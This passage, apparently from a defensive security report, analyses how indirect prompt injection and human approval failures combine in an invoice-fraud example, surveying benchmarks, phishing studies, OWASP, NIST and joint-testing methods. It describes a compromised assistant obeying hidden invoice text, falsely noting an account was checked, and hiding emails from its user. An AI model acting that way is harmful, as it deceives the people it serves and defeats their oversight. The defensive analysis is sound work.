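An update that makes the AI safer can also raise the conditional miss rate. In the example with crude and skilful invoices, suppose a new version of the assistant resists every crude invoice but still fails on 11% of the skilful ones. Its attack success rate falls from 2% to 1.1%. But every invoice that now fools the assistant is skilful, so the clerk's conditional miss rate rises from 32.5% to 55%. The chance of a loss falls only from 0.65% to about 0.61%. A company that multiplied the new attack success rate by the old conditional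 miss rate would wrongly conclude that its risk had nearly halved, to 0.36%.

People also change, sometimes within a single session, as Anthropic's testers did. A single conditional miss rate is therefore an average over fresh and tired reviewers, and an attacker may be able to choose which to face.

Taking part in one test can change a person's result in the next. Li and colleagues found that participants who missed an attack often trusted agents more afterwards. One teacher had believed that AI output needed double or triple checking, but concluded after the session that "this was just fine". Among participants who noticed an attack while using one of the two stronger kinds of warning, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future. The study did not follow up with participants, so it is unknown whether that caution lasts.

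### Can a company just assume that the person always fails?

The company can avoid testing staff by assuming that the clerk approves everything. The conditional miss rate is then 100%, so the chance of a loss equals the chance that the assistant is compromised, which is 2% for the invoice. The true figure can't be higher, however strongly the two failures depend on each other.

The assumption is only slightly pessimistic if people perform as badly as they did in Anthropic's study, since 2% is close to 1.7%. It also avoids counting a tired employee's click as a second line of defence.

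The ceiling is only as reliable as the 2% figure. If that figure is an average over standard test attacks, a thief who looks for a better attack may succeed much more often. The ceiling also covers only losses that pass through a compromised assistant. The thief can still fool the clerk with an ordinary email, or steal the clerk's password and use an assistant that is working correctly.

More importantly, the assumption makes every form of human review look equally worthless. With the prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the chance of a loss would be 1.1% per invoice for the short description and about 0.5% for the most helpful design. The shortcut gives 2% for both, so the company can't use it to choose between them. If the clerk phoned the supplier about every new account, and this failed to stop the fraud one time in 100, the true figure would be 0.02%, and the shortcut would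 overstate the risk a hundredfold. A manager who relied on the shortcut could cancel the phone calls to save time and see no change in the calculated risk.

Nuclear analysts use the same assumption, but only as a first step. They set the chance of every human error to 100%, or as near as their computers can handle, to find the combinations of errors that could matter. Then they use realistic values for those combinations. A company could do the same with its 300 pairs. If it can tolerate a loss in 0.1% of attempts, it needn't test staff on any pair where even a determined attacker compromises the AI less often than that. If this left 30 pairs, estimating the conditional miss rate for each to within two percentage points would take about 13,700 trials instead of 137,000.

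## What do today's tests and frameworks leave out?

Many companies test both their staff and their AI tools, and several published frameworks list what to check. Almost none of this measures the conditional miss rate. Phishing simulations test people with no AI assistant involved, and most AI security tests either leave out the user or replace them with a script.

### Phishing simulations test people without the AI

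In 2023, UC San Diego Health ran a trial of phishing training. For eight months, it sent each of its 19,789 employees one fake phishing email a month. Most of those who clicked the link saw a training page, but a control group saw only an error message.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found that training reduced the rate at which employees clicked on phishing emails by only 1.7 percentage points compared with a control group. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who had just taken the annual security course did no better than those who hadn't taken it for over a year. People who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but people who finish such exercises may be more careful to begin with.

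The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in an email about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked the one in an email about vacation policy. A security team could improve its score a lot by sending emails that are easier to recognize as phishing. A single month's score also understates what a patient attacker can achieve, because 9.7% of employees had clicked by the end of the first month and 56% by the end of the eighth.

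Training may even do some harm. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 17 campaigns of fake emails sent to 19,341 employees of a research university between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap arose because some people click more than others. But the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page in itself raised the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suspect that a mistake without consequences can make people bolder. Some page designs largely removed the effect, including pages that explicitly encouraged people to report suspicious emails.

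The two studies are compatible. Everyone who clicked at the university saw a training page, so Hydari and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. Ho and colleagues could, because people in their control group who clicked got no training.

Neither study involved an AI assistant, and UC San Diego Health also set its mail filters to let the fake emails through. When the settings were wrong for two groups of employees, Microsoft's filter quarantined nearly all of the messages. The trial therefore measured how people respond to emails that a working filter would have caught. Emails that get past a working filter may also be harder for people to recognise.

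The results may not carry over from one email to another, let alone to a note from an AI assistant. Hydari and colleagues found that a click in one email better predicted a click in the next when the two emails used similar kinds of persuasion.

### AI security tests replace the user with a script

The largest recent test of indirect prompt injection was a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with sponsors that included AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models.

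The competition came closer to a combined test than most benchmarks do. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also met certain conditions, which always included hiding the attack from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker's text makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

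But no real user took part. The organisers wrote the conversation that led up to the attack, and an AI model graded the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those its reply also passed the check, which gives the 8.5%. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply passed only 24% of the time.

The 53% is based on whether a grading model found signs of the attack in the reply, so it isn't a conditional miss rate for human readers. A busy person might overlook signs that the grading model caught. But someone who remembers that a contract is due this week might notice that the summary doesn't mention it, even if the reply contains nothing suspicious.

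Unlike most attackers, the participants could also read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn, but warn that even low rates matter for agents that process thousands of outside messages a day.

Other benchmarks test whether an agent falls for phishing that contains no hidden commands. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave six email agents phishing messages from old public collections, and the agents handled every one safely. The researchers then had AI models write new phishing emails and improve them based on how the agents responded. They used what they learned to attack nine other agents. Four of these recognised fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%.

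The agents were better at recognising emails that used authority or urgency than emails that seemed to continue an existing piece of work. The correlations were weak and came from only 180 evaluations, but when the researchers rewrote the emails to rely on authority and urgency, both agents they tested recognised every one. This could be a problem for users, because urgency is a standard warning sign in phishing training. If an agent removes the urgent-sounding emails, the ones that reach its user will show fewer of the signs the user has learned to look for.

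Tan and colleagues treated the agent's decision as final. An agent failed if it drafted an unsafe reply, although many real assistants leave a draft for the user to check before sending. The benchmark doesn't measure how many of those drafts a user would have stopped.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026), a benchmark of 220,000 trials, also leaves out the user. Litvak varied the standing instructions that a company gives its email agent. One older model, GPT-4o mini, let through under 1% of phishing emails when told to put security first and 97% when told to be efficient. A company that writes its own instructions therefore can't assume that a model's published score applies to its assistant.

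Litvak argues for relying more on automated defences, citing a trial with 12,511 employees in which phishing training made no significant difference. He considers an agent that decides alone more dangerous than one that flags emails for a person to judge. The difference in danger depends on how often the person corrects the agent, which his benchmark doesn't measure.

It would be impractical to have employees judge 220,000 emails or sit through 272,000 attacks each time a new model appeared, so there is good reason to leave people out of these tests. But the result is misleading if a company treats it as the risk from using the assistant.

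### What the frameworks require

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications comes closest to naming the combined attack. Its ninth item, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" (ASI09), covers attacks that use people's trust in an agent to obtain unsafe approvals or sensitive information. Companies are supposed to consider how the ten items connect, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes a possible chain that starts with a hijacked goal and ends with a person trusting the agent too much.

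OWASP gives nine guidelines for dealing with ASI09, several of which the developer Will Velida quotes in *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*. They include extra approval steps for risky actions, tamper-proof records, a way for users to report suspicious behaviour, and visible warnings when an agent is uncertain. OWASP also asks companies to keep training the people who oversee agents. Ordinary phishing training doesn't cover that work.

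These guidelines would help, but a company could follow all of them without measuring how often its staff approve a compromised agent's requests. The extra approval steps also depend on the human judgement that the attack exploits.

Suppliers can interpret ASI09 more narrowly. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* matches it with controls that prevent data leaks and detect interactions that are risky or break company rules. Such controls might stop an agent from persuading an employee to reveal a password. They would help less in the invoice case, where the clerk approves a payment and no data leaks.

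In *OWASP ASI09 Explained*, the security company Zealynx describes an audit that comes closer to a joint test. The audit checks how many approval requests an agent can make and whether each one shows the real effect of the action. It also feeds manipulative text into the system and scores whether the software flags it, but doesn't observe what an employee does with the text.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains two catalogues of attack techniques. ATT&CK covers attacks on conventional computer systems, including phishing, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI, including prompt injection. ATLAS also has entries for phishing and for making a model's answer look trustworthy to its user, so an analyst could describe most of the invoice attack with ATLAS alone. But the catalogues describe what attackers do and don't include a way for a company to measure how its employees respond.

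NIST's 2024 Generative AI Profile lists 12 risks, and it puts prompt injection under "information security" and automation bias under "human-AI configuration". It does suggest involving end users and operators in tests that cover a variety of scenarios, such as a crisis. Such tests come close to assessing both weaknesses together, but a company could run them without first compromising the AI.

The preliminary draft of a newer NIST document, the Cyber AI Profile of December 2025, has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Prompt injection fits best under the first, and training staff to expect AI-written phishing fits best under the third. A company could work through both areas and still not consider what happens when a compromised assistant misleads a trained employee.

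The European Union's AI Act covers both human and machine weaknesses, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively and that its design helps them stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires the system to withstand outsiders' attempts to change its output by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Article 9 requires providers to consider, as part of their risk management, how the Act's requirements for such systems interact.

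That gives regulators a good basis for expecting a joint test, though the Act doesn't explicitly require one. Technical standards will supply much of the detail. The OWASP AI Exchange has contributed 70 pages to one of the drafts, prEN 18282, according to its *AI Security Overview*. The clerk's payment assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so even a strict standard might not apply to it.

### Different teams own different halves

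In many companies, one team runs security awareness training, another tests software, and a third builds or buys the AI tools. These teams use different suppliers and different scores. UC San Diego Health, for example, used material from KnowBe4 for its annual security course and a platform from Proofpoint for its phishing simulations. An AI team is more likely to look at a model's attack success rate, which may come from the model's developer or a specialist such as Gray Swan.

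The screen where the clerk approves payments may be nobody's responsibility. If the company bought the assistant, only the supplier can redesign the screen, and Zealynx says technical reviewers are likely to dismiss ASI09 as a user experience problem rather than a security problem.

Outside requirements help keep the teams apart. Ho and colleagues note that organisations run security training partly to satisfy regulations and insurers. The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends annual awareness training and monthly simulated attacks for medium and large healthcare organisations. A security manager who wanted to try a joint test would probably have to pay for it on top of this training and these simulations.

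The people who train staff may also never see the guidance on agents. OWASP wrote its first report on threats to agents for developers, architects, engineers and security professionals, with guides for other roles to follow. TechRepublic reports that many organisations were using agents that their IT and security teams didn't know about. Those teams could hardly have tested how employees react to them.

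### Human error or software flaw?

Suppose the invoice fraud has happened and the company has to record its cause. The payment log shows that the clerk approved the transfer, which suggests that the cause was human error and the remedy is more training. If an investigator finds the hidden text in the invoice, the company may instead record a software flaw and update the software. If the form has room for only one cause, the record will not show that the attack used both weaknesses.

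The usual severity score for software flaws accounts for the user only crudely. Version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System lowers a flaw's score if a user has to do something for the attack to work. EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10, but would have scored about 8.2 if the attack had still required a click. A lower score is reasonable when the attacker needs someone's help, but the formula makes the same reduction whether 2% or 86% of users would give that help.

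Combined attacks are also hard to count. When OWASP launched its Top 10, Sotiropoulos and colleagues named a real incident or demonstration for six of the ten items, but not for ASI09. Zealynx says public cases with that label are rare because the list is new. Investigators may also file a case under the prompt injection that started it. However, PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* lists "invoice copilot fraud" as an example from real use, and it sounds much like the clerk's case.

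Better records would make classification easier. In *Input threats*, the OWASP AI Exchange suggests logging whether a person approved each of an agent's actions or the agent acted alone, along with identifiers that link the steps. An investigator could then trace the clerk's payment back to the email. The log should also keep what the clerk saw when approving the payment. If it records that a human approved the payment but omits the assistant's false note that the account had been checked, the clerk looks more careless than they were.

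### Would a single red team close the gap?

A red team simulates an attacker to find weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should become a specialised form of cyber red teaming, the older practice of attacking a company's computer systems with its permission. This could combine tests of people with tests of AI, because cyber red teams already use social engineering when the client allows it.

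Sinha and colleagues cite a review that shows how separate cyber red teaming and AI red teaming are. None of its 69 papers on cyber red teaming reported exploiting an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teaming did, but none of them reported scanning for weaknesses or exploiting conventional software. Cyber red teams have formal rules for what they may attack, methods for imitating realistic attackers, and established ways to report what they find. Sinha and colleagues think it would be quicker and cheaper to extend these to AI than to build new ones.

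Opponents argue that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own specialists, with separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward programmes for finding them. They worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Some AI weaknesses are unlike ordinary bugs. Sinha and colleagues accept that many have no known fix, but reply that this difference doesn't matter to an attacker.

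For combined attacks, the case for merging the teams is stronger than the case for keeping them separate. A merged team could place hidden text in an invoice, let the company's own assistant read it, and see whether a clerk approves the payment. The result would go into one report, so no team could treat the attack as someone else's problem. The team would still need expertise on how people come to trust AI. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting psychologists, but their concern is psychosocial harms such as damage to mental health rather than the deception of employees.

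A red team exercise also involves too few people to measure the miss rate reliably. If a clerk approves the payment, the company knows the attack can work. If five clerks in a row refuse it, their true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, because even at that rate all five would refuse about 5% of the time. Testing more clerks is difficult because by then they have probably heard about the test.

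## What would a combined threat analysis contain?

A threat model is a structured account of what someone could attack, who might do it, how, and what would prevent it. A combined one treats the clerk and the assistant in the invoice case as parts of the same system. Existing methods each do some of this, so an analyst has to put them together. The work has eight steps:

1. Name the losses the company wants to prevent.
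2. Draw the people and the AI in one diagram.
3. Mark the trust boundaries.
4. Build an attack tree.
5. Estimate or bound the chance of each branch.
6. Test the riskiest pairs of human and AI weaknesses together.
7. Make one person responsible for the result.
8. List the changes that call for a new test.

### Name the losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars, begins with the losses an organisation can't accept. Its security version, STPA-Sec, also starts there and considers attackers only at the end, to explain how a loss could happen. Security teams often start with attackers and their methods, but a list of losses stays short and doesn't go out of date when attackers find a new method.

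*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to AI agents. The analyst lists everyone the agent affects and what each of them values, then defines a possible loss for each value. In the paper's example, an agent moves a meeting that clashes with its user's medical appointment, then emails the colleagues involved and reveals what the appointment is for. The user loses privacy, which they valued, even though nobody attacked the agent.

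In the invoice case, the company wants its money to reach its suppliers, so the main loss is a payment to a thief. The suppliers want their money on time, so a late payment is also a loss. If the analyst leaves out late payments, a check that stops every payment will seem to be the best safeguard. The clerk wants to be treated fairly, so being blamed for a fraud that the assistant's false note concealed would be a loss too.

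### Draw the clerk as part of the system

Security analysts usually draw a system as a data-flow diagram, with symbols for programs and arrows for the data passing between them. People generally appear at the edge, as outsiders who exchange data with the system. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) instead draws the people who oversee an AI system as a process inside the application. The paper comes from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and two academic partners. Its diagram also includes the AI system, its users, the overseers' own software, the management and an outside advisory board.

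For the invoice, a table can hold most of what the diagram would show.

| Part of the system | What it receives | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, or a thief in the supplier's mailbox | Replies from the company | Send invoices |
| Assistant | The whole email, including text the clerk can't see | Prepare payments and write notes |
| Clerk | The prepared payment, the assistant's note and the visible part of the invoice | Approve or refuse payments, phone the supplier |
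| Payment system | Approved payments | Send money |
| Finance manager | Reports from the clerk | Change payment limits and approval rules |

Everything the clerk receives comes either from the thief's email or from an assistant that has read it. Even a more careful clerk who compared the note, the payment and the invoice would have no independent evidence. The only way to get some is the phone call, which isn't a routine step, so the clerk has to decide to make it.

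The BSI diagram has an arrow that runs from the AI's users to the overseers without passing through the AI. Ditz and colleagues apply their model to an eye clinic where AI helps doctors assess retinal scans. There the arrow stands for the doctor's conversation with the patient, which may reveal that the AI's suggestion doesn't fit.

The clinic example also shows a conflict of interest. The doctor both uses the AI and oversees it, and might neglect the oversight if doing it properly would expose their own mistake. The clerk has the same conflict, because a clerk who becomes suspicious of a new account in March may realise that they approved a payment to it in February. Ditz and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight for such cases, so the company could have a second employee approve new bank details.

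### Mark the trust boundaries

The BSI model has five boundaries where rights change. One separates the users from the AI, and the other four separate the overseers from the users, the AI, the management, and the advisory board. Ditz and colleagues count the right to intervene as a privilege, so an overseer who can stop the AI has higher privileges than the AI.

The clerk therefore formally ranks above the assistant, but whether this protects the company depends on four conditions that the paper takes from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers must understand the system well enough, have the power to intervene, be in control of their own actions, and want to do the job properly. Fatigue can undermine the third condition. The BSI model lists all four as assets to protect, alongside the usual ones such as confidential data, so a clerk's tiredness counts as a security problem.

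Analysts can then go through the diagram with STRIDE, a standard list of six kinds of threat. The table applies it to the invoice.

| STRIDE threat | Question for the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (using a false identity) | Can someone pose as the supplier or the clerk? |
| Tampering | Can text in an email change a payment? |
| Repudiation (acting without leaving proof) | Do the records show what the clerk saw before approving? |
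| Information disclosure | Can the assistant reveal payment data to outsiders? |
| Denial of service | Can someone stop the clerk from checking payments? |
| Elevation of privilege | Can a stranger's email lead to something only the clerk may authorise? |

Ditz and colleagues consider denial-of-service attacks on networks and software but not on the overseers' attention, which is the target in the scheme that Tag and colleagues described. An analyst who uses the Ditz model should add attacks on attention.

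As a minimum, they recommend intrusion detection, encryption, defences against network overload, openness about the system's components, staff training and continual red teaming. Much of this would do little in the invoice case, because the thief's email comes from the supplier's real mailbox by the normal route. The recommended training includes phishing simulations, but training at UC San Diego Health barely reduced clicks on phishing links. Red teaming looks more useful, as long as the test includes the clerk.

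The BSI model contains no probabilities. Ditz and colleagues suggest that companies assess how easy each threat is to exploit and how much damage it could do. They also say their abstract diagram is only a starting point, to which a company must add its own software and hardware.

### Look for approvals that are unsafe

STPA-Sec can find problems that a search for broken components would miss. The analyst takes each command that someone in the system can give, such as the clerk's approval, and considers four ways it could lead to a loss.

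| How an approval can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The clerk gives it when they shouldn't | The money goes to the thief |
| The clerk withholds it when the company needs it | A genuine supplier goes unpaid and stops deliveries |
| The clerk gives it at the wrong time | The payment leaves before the supplier has confirmed the new account |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | One approval of a new account covers every later payment to it |

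The last row is easy to overlook. A test of whether clerks catch a bad invoice would count a wrong approval as one failure. But if the approval also adds the thief's account to the list of known suppliers, the thief can keep sending invoices.

STPA-Sec traces many unsafe commands to false beliefs held by the person giving them. The clerk believes that somebody has checked the account, which would make approving the payment reasonable. Showing the clerk the date of the last confirmed call to the supplier might correct that belief, but telling the clerk to be more careful doesn't.

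STPA-Sec takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 commands, which could produce 80 unsafe commands and 320 ways for them to cause a loss. A company could start with the commands that move money or send data outside. The method also doesn't estimate how often a clerk would give an unsafe approval.

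### Build the attack tree

An attack tree puts a loss at the top and divides it into the ways an attacker could cause it. Some branches need every step beneath them to succeed, while others need only one. A simple tree for the invoice has three branches, any one of which is enough:

- **The company pays the thief through a compromised assistant.** Text in an invoice changes the payment that the assistant prepares, and the clerk approves it.
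- **The company pays the thief because of an ordinary email.** The clerk believes a false message about new bank details, and nobody phones the supplier.
- **The company pays the thief through a stolen account.** The clerk gives away a password, the assistant prepares a payment for whoever is logged in, and the same login is enough to approve it.

The first and third branches combine human and AI steps. In the third, the AI step is the assistant helping the thief find and prepare the payment. If the thief could do that just as easily by hand, the branch is an ordinary account theft.

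The tree also shows which fixes cover several branches. A phone call to the supplier could stop all three if the payment system requires one before paying a new account. Better resistance to prompt injection would affect only the first.

### Find out which human mistakes matter

The step "the clerk approves it" is vague because clerks can approve a payment for many reasons. Two lines of research on security protocols make such steps more precise.

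A protocol is a fixed exchange of messages, such as the one between a browser and a bank. Analysts traditionally checked the messages between computers and assumed that the people involved would do their part. In 2007, the security researcher Carl Ellison argued for analysing the whole "ceremony", which includes people as participants and speech and screens as channels. An analyst can then check the phone call to the supplier, including who calls whom, where the number comes from and what the two people compare. This would show that calling the number on the thief's invoice gives no protection, even though it follows the rule.

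*Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2016) includes human error in a mathematical model of security protocols. It defines an error as any departure from the steps the protocol assigns to a person. An infallible person makes no errors, while an untrained person may do anything, including whatever an attacker asks. People between these extremes don't know the protocol but always follow a simple rule, such as never entering a password anywhere except on their own device. A program called Tamarin searches for attacks that would work against each kind of person.

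In one of their examples, a customer enters a payment on a computer that an attacker controls. The bank sends the payment details it received to a separate device that the customer can trust, which displays them and waits for the customer to press OK. This is secure if the customer is infallible, but an untrained customer presses OK without reading the details and confirms the attacker's payment.

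The researchers then made the device show a code that the customer had to type in, so that nobody could approve without looking at the display. Tamarin still found an attack, because a customer can copy the code and ignore the payment details next to it. This version was secure only for customers who compared the details with the payment they intended.

In the model, the compromised assistant corresponds to the attacker's computer. Sending the clerk a confirmation code by phone would therefore add little unless the clerk also compares the account number. But the model assumes that customers already know which payment they want, perhaps from a note on paper. The clerk doesn't remember the supplier's account number and may have only the invoice to compare it with. Checking the account number works only if the company keeps its own record of confirmed accounts that the assistant can't change.

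Basin and colleagues also compared six ways of logging in with a phone, extending them where possible to cover messages such as payments. Only Phoolproof protected the message even when the customer was untrained. The customer enters the payment on the trusted device, which signs it before the attacker's computer receives it. The company could do something similar by having the clerk choose the payee from the payment system's list of confirmed accounts, outside the assistant. A careless approval then couldn't send money to a new account. The risk would shift to adding accounts to the list, which happens much less often and so leaves more time for a proper check.

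*Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* (2022) develops this approach with an ordered set of human threat models, which Tamarin checks one at a time and analysts can extend. Analysts can use these models to find which mistakes would let an attacker in, but not how often a clerk would make them. Basin and colleagues also assume that someone who knows a rule never breaks it, and they accept that most people don't fit neatly into their categories.

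### Put numbers on the tree, or at least limits

The analyst now needs to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds through each branch. If a branch requires both people and AI to fail and nobody has measured the conditional miss rate, the analyst can still set an upper limit on that chance by assuming that the clerk approves everything.

Suppose a thief's chance of success is 1.1% through the compromised assistant, 1% through the ordinary email and 0.5% through the stolen account. If the thief tries each route once, the chance that at least one works is between 1.1% (the largest of the three) and 2.6% (their sum), however the outcomes depend on each other. Making the assistant completely resistant to hidden text would still leave a chance of between 1% and 1.5%, so a company that had planned to spend its whole budget on the assistant might reconsider.

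These limits also help determine what to test. A joint test is worth running where the loss would be serious and the result could change a decision. For example, the company needs to know how often clerks would approve an unconfirmed account if it is choosing between a short approval screen and a fuller one that takes twice as long. It doesn't need to know this if the payment system already rejects all such accounts.

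### Test the clerk and the assistant together

In a joint test, staff volunteers do realistic work in a copy of the company's system, with an assistant that sometimes misbehaves. Suppose 36 people from several accounts offices take part, and the company randomly divides them into three groups of 12, all handling the same 60 invoices. The first group's assistant prepares one payment to a false account and adds a note saying it has checked the account. The second group's assistant works properly, and that payment is genuine. The third group has no assistant and receives an ordinary email asking for a change of bank details.

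Comparing the first group with the third shows whether people are worse at stopping the fraud when it reaches them through the assistant. The second group shows how often people refuse the same payment when it is legitimate.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative website designs, each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an AI agent. Using the same people in both conditions requires fewer participants and removes differences between groups. But a clerk who discovers one false account will probably look for another, so separate groups are safer for a test of rare fraud.

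The participants in that study watched recordings of the agent, which avoided long waits and differences between runs. A company could record its own assistant during an AI security test and replay the recording to the clerks. Then every trial would include a compromise, and the false note would be one the assistant had really written. But a clerk couldn't ask the recorded assistant how it checked the account.

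The test should produce at least four measures.

| Measure | What to count | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Harm stopped | The share of harmful payments that clerks refuse | It gives the conditional miss rate |
| Legitimate work blocked | The share of genuine payments that clerks refuse or delay | A clerk who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score |
| Time taken | The median time per payment | Staff may skip a slow check in a busy week |
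| Reporting | The share of clerks who report the problem, and how soon | A clerk who refuses silently leaves colleagues exposed |

Confidence and visible effort are poor substitutes for these. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. A clerk could likewise open the invoice, find the total and date correct, and never compare the account number with an independent record. The clerk would seem careful if oversight were measured by the number of documents opened.

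Twelve people per group is a small sample, but it may be enough for a decision. If ten of the 12 approve the false payment, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is about 52% to 98%, so the company should stop relying on the approval. If two approve it, the interval is about 2% to 48%. If seven people approve it in one group and four in another, the difference could easily be chance, and the company would need more volunteers to tell whether the groups really differ.

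### Limits on deceiving staff

The test has to hide the false account from the clerks, because they would look for it if they knew about it. Anthropic's study of permission prompts is a reasonable model, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and no dangerous command ever ran.

Unlike a hired tester, a clerk may feel unable to refuse when the boss asks them to take part. Someone outside the clerk's line of management should therefore do the recruiting, and managers shouldn't learn who declined or see individual results. The company can learn whether its approval screen works from the totals. If a poor result could affect someone's pay, staff would have a reason to hide mistakes in the test and perhaps in real attacks too.

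The content of the deception also needs limits. Spotting a false bank account is part of the job the clerk agreed to practise. A fake message about redundancies or a sick relative might get more clicks, but it would cause distress unrelated to approving invoices.

Testers should tell all participants what happened, including those who noticed nothing, on the day of the test. In the study by Li and colleagues, most of the people who noticed a risk said the experience had made them more cautious. Talking to those who noticed nothing gives them a chance to learn from the test too.

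A surprise test during normal work would be more realistic, because thieves don't ask for consent, and companies already send fake phishing emails without warning. But an assistant that misbehaves in the live payment system could send real money to the wrong place, and a clerk who has to guess whether the assistant's mistakes are part of a test can't use it properly. The company could limit surprise tests to things it can safely undo, such as a test payment that the bank has agreed to reject, and tell staff in advance that such tests will happen during the year.

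### Would limiting the damage make the analysis unnecessary?

If an attacker who controls the assistant can do little with it, the company may not need to know how often clerks are deceived. OpenAI makes a strong case for limiting assistants in this way, though it doesn't argue against studying people.

Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. One example from 2025 looked like an ordinary email about a company restructuring, and worked in 50% of tests with a particular request from the user. Filters usually don't catch such messages, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

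OpenAI therefore assumes that some manipulation will succeed and tries to limit its effects. It compares an AI agent to a customer service employee who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the employee, so the company's software caps the refunds. OpenAI advises developers to put the same controls on an agent that a human in the same job would have.

This advice works well for the invoice example. If the assistant can prepare payments only to confirmed accounts and can't edit the list, hidden text can't cause a payment to a new account. The company can then remove that branch from the tree without testing any clerks. An analyst should look for such fixes before planning experiments, since they often cost less and still work when staff are tired or distracted.

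But a person can override many limits. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outsider, OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. When it asks, the protection again depends on the conditional miss rate. In Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside. Users can still switch out of auto mode or run the command themselves, and a clerk or programmer in a hurry may do so.

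Doshi and colleagues propose four kinds of rule for an agent's actions: always block, always require, allow without asking, and ask the user. Software outside the agent enforces the rules, so a manipulated agent can't ignore them. The researchers checked the idea with Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a system for every violation up to a set size. Alloy found no violations with the rules in place. But the model treats the user's confirmation as one of the steps that make a transfer safe. The check can prove that the system asked for confirmation, but a transfer the user wrongly approved would still count as safe.

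How well a payment limit works also depends on how people behave. Suppose the assistant pays small invoices itself and the clerk approves the rest on Friday afternoon. A $10,000 limit sends the clerk ten invoices a week, and a $1,000 limit sends 100. The lower limit reduces what the assistant can pay without approval, but it also leaves the clerk less time to check each invoice.

If the clerk missed as much as Anthropic's testers did (about 83% early in a session and 95% after 50 or more prompts), a thief who used the assistant to request $50,000 would get an average of $41,500 under the higher limit. Under the lower limit, a request reviewed late in a session would get an average of $47,500. The lower limit would help against thefts of between $1,000 and $10,000, which the assistant would otherwise pay without the clerk's review, but the clerk would still miss most of them.

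The choice of limit matters more if the clerk is more attentive. If the miss rate were 20% for the short pile and 60% for the long one, the thief would average $10,000 under the higher limit and $30,000 under the lower one. The company can't choose the best limit without knowing how its clerks' attention changes with the number of approvals. It can avoid needing to know this only by setting a cap that nobody in the office can override, and then it needs another way to pay large genuine invoices.

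A second channel, such as the phone call, has a similar problem. Suppose clerks skip the call for 10% of new accounts because they are busy, and the call fails to expose the fraud 1% of the time when they make it. The miss rate is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 10.9%. Nearly all of that comes from skipped calls, so a better script would barely reduce it. The payment system could refuse a new account until someone records a call, but a clerk can record a call without making it. The call would be harder to skip if a second employee had to make it, as long as that employee doesn't assume the first one has already checked.

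OpenAI expects the most intelligent models to resist social engineering better than people do, though using them may not always be practical or affordable. If these models do prove more resistant, the branch of the analysis that covers a compromised assistant will shrink, but thieves will still be able to use ordinary emails and stolen passwords, and will have more reason to do so.

### One owner, and reasons to test again

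Someone has to be responsible for the whole tree. For the invoice fraud, the finance manager is a good choice, because the finance department would lose the money and the manager can change the payment limits, the approval rules and the clerks' workload. The security and AI teams can run the tests and advise. If either team were responsible for the analysis, it would tend to recommend what it can provide, which is training for the security team and software for the AI team.

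The finance manager shouldn't be the only person to judge the results, because they may expose flaws in the manager's own rules. The conflict of interest that Ditz and colleagues describe for doctors applies here too. Someone outside the department, such as an internal auditor, could review the test and check that the agreed changes happen.

The owner also needs a list of changes that make the old results unreliable:

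- The supplier updates the assistant's model, or gives it a new tool or access to more data.
- The approval screen or its default settings change.
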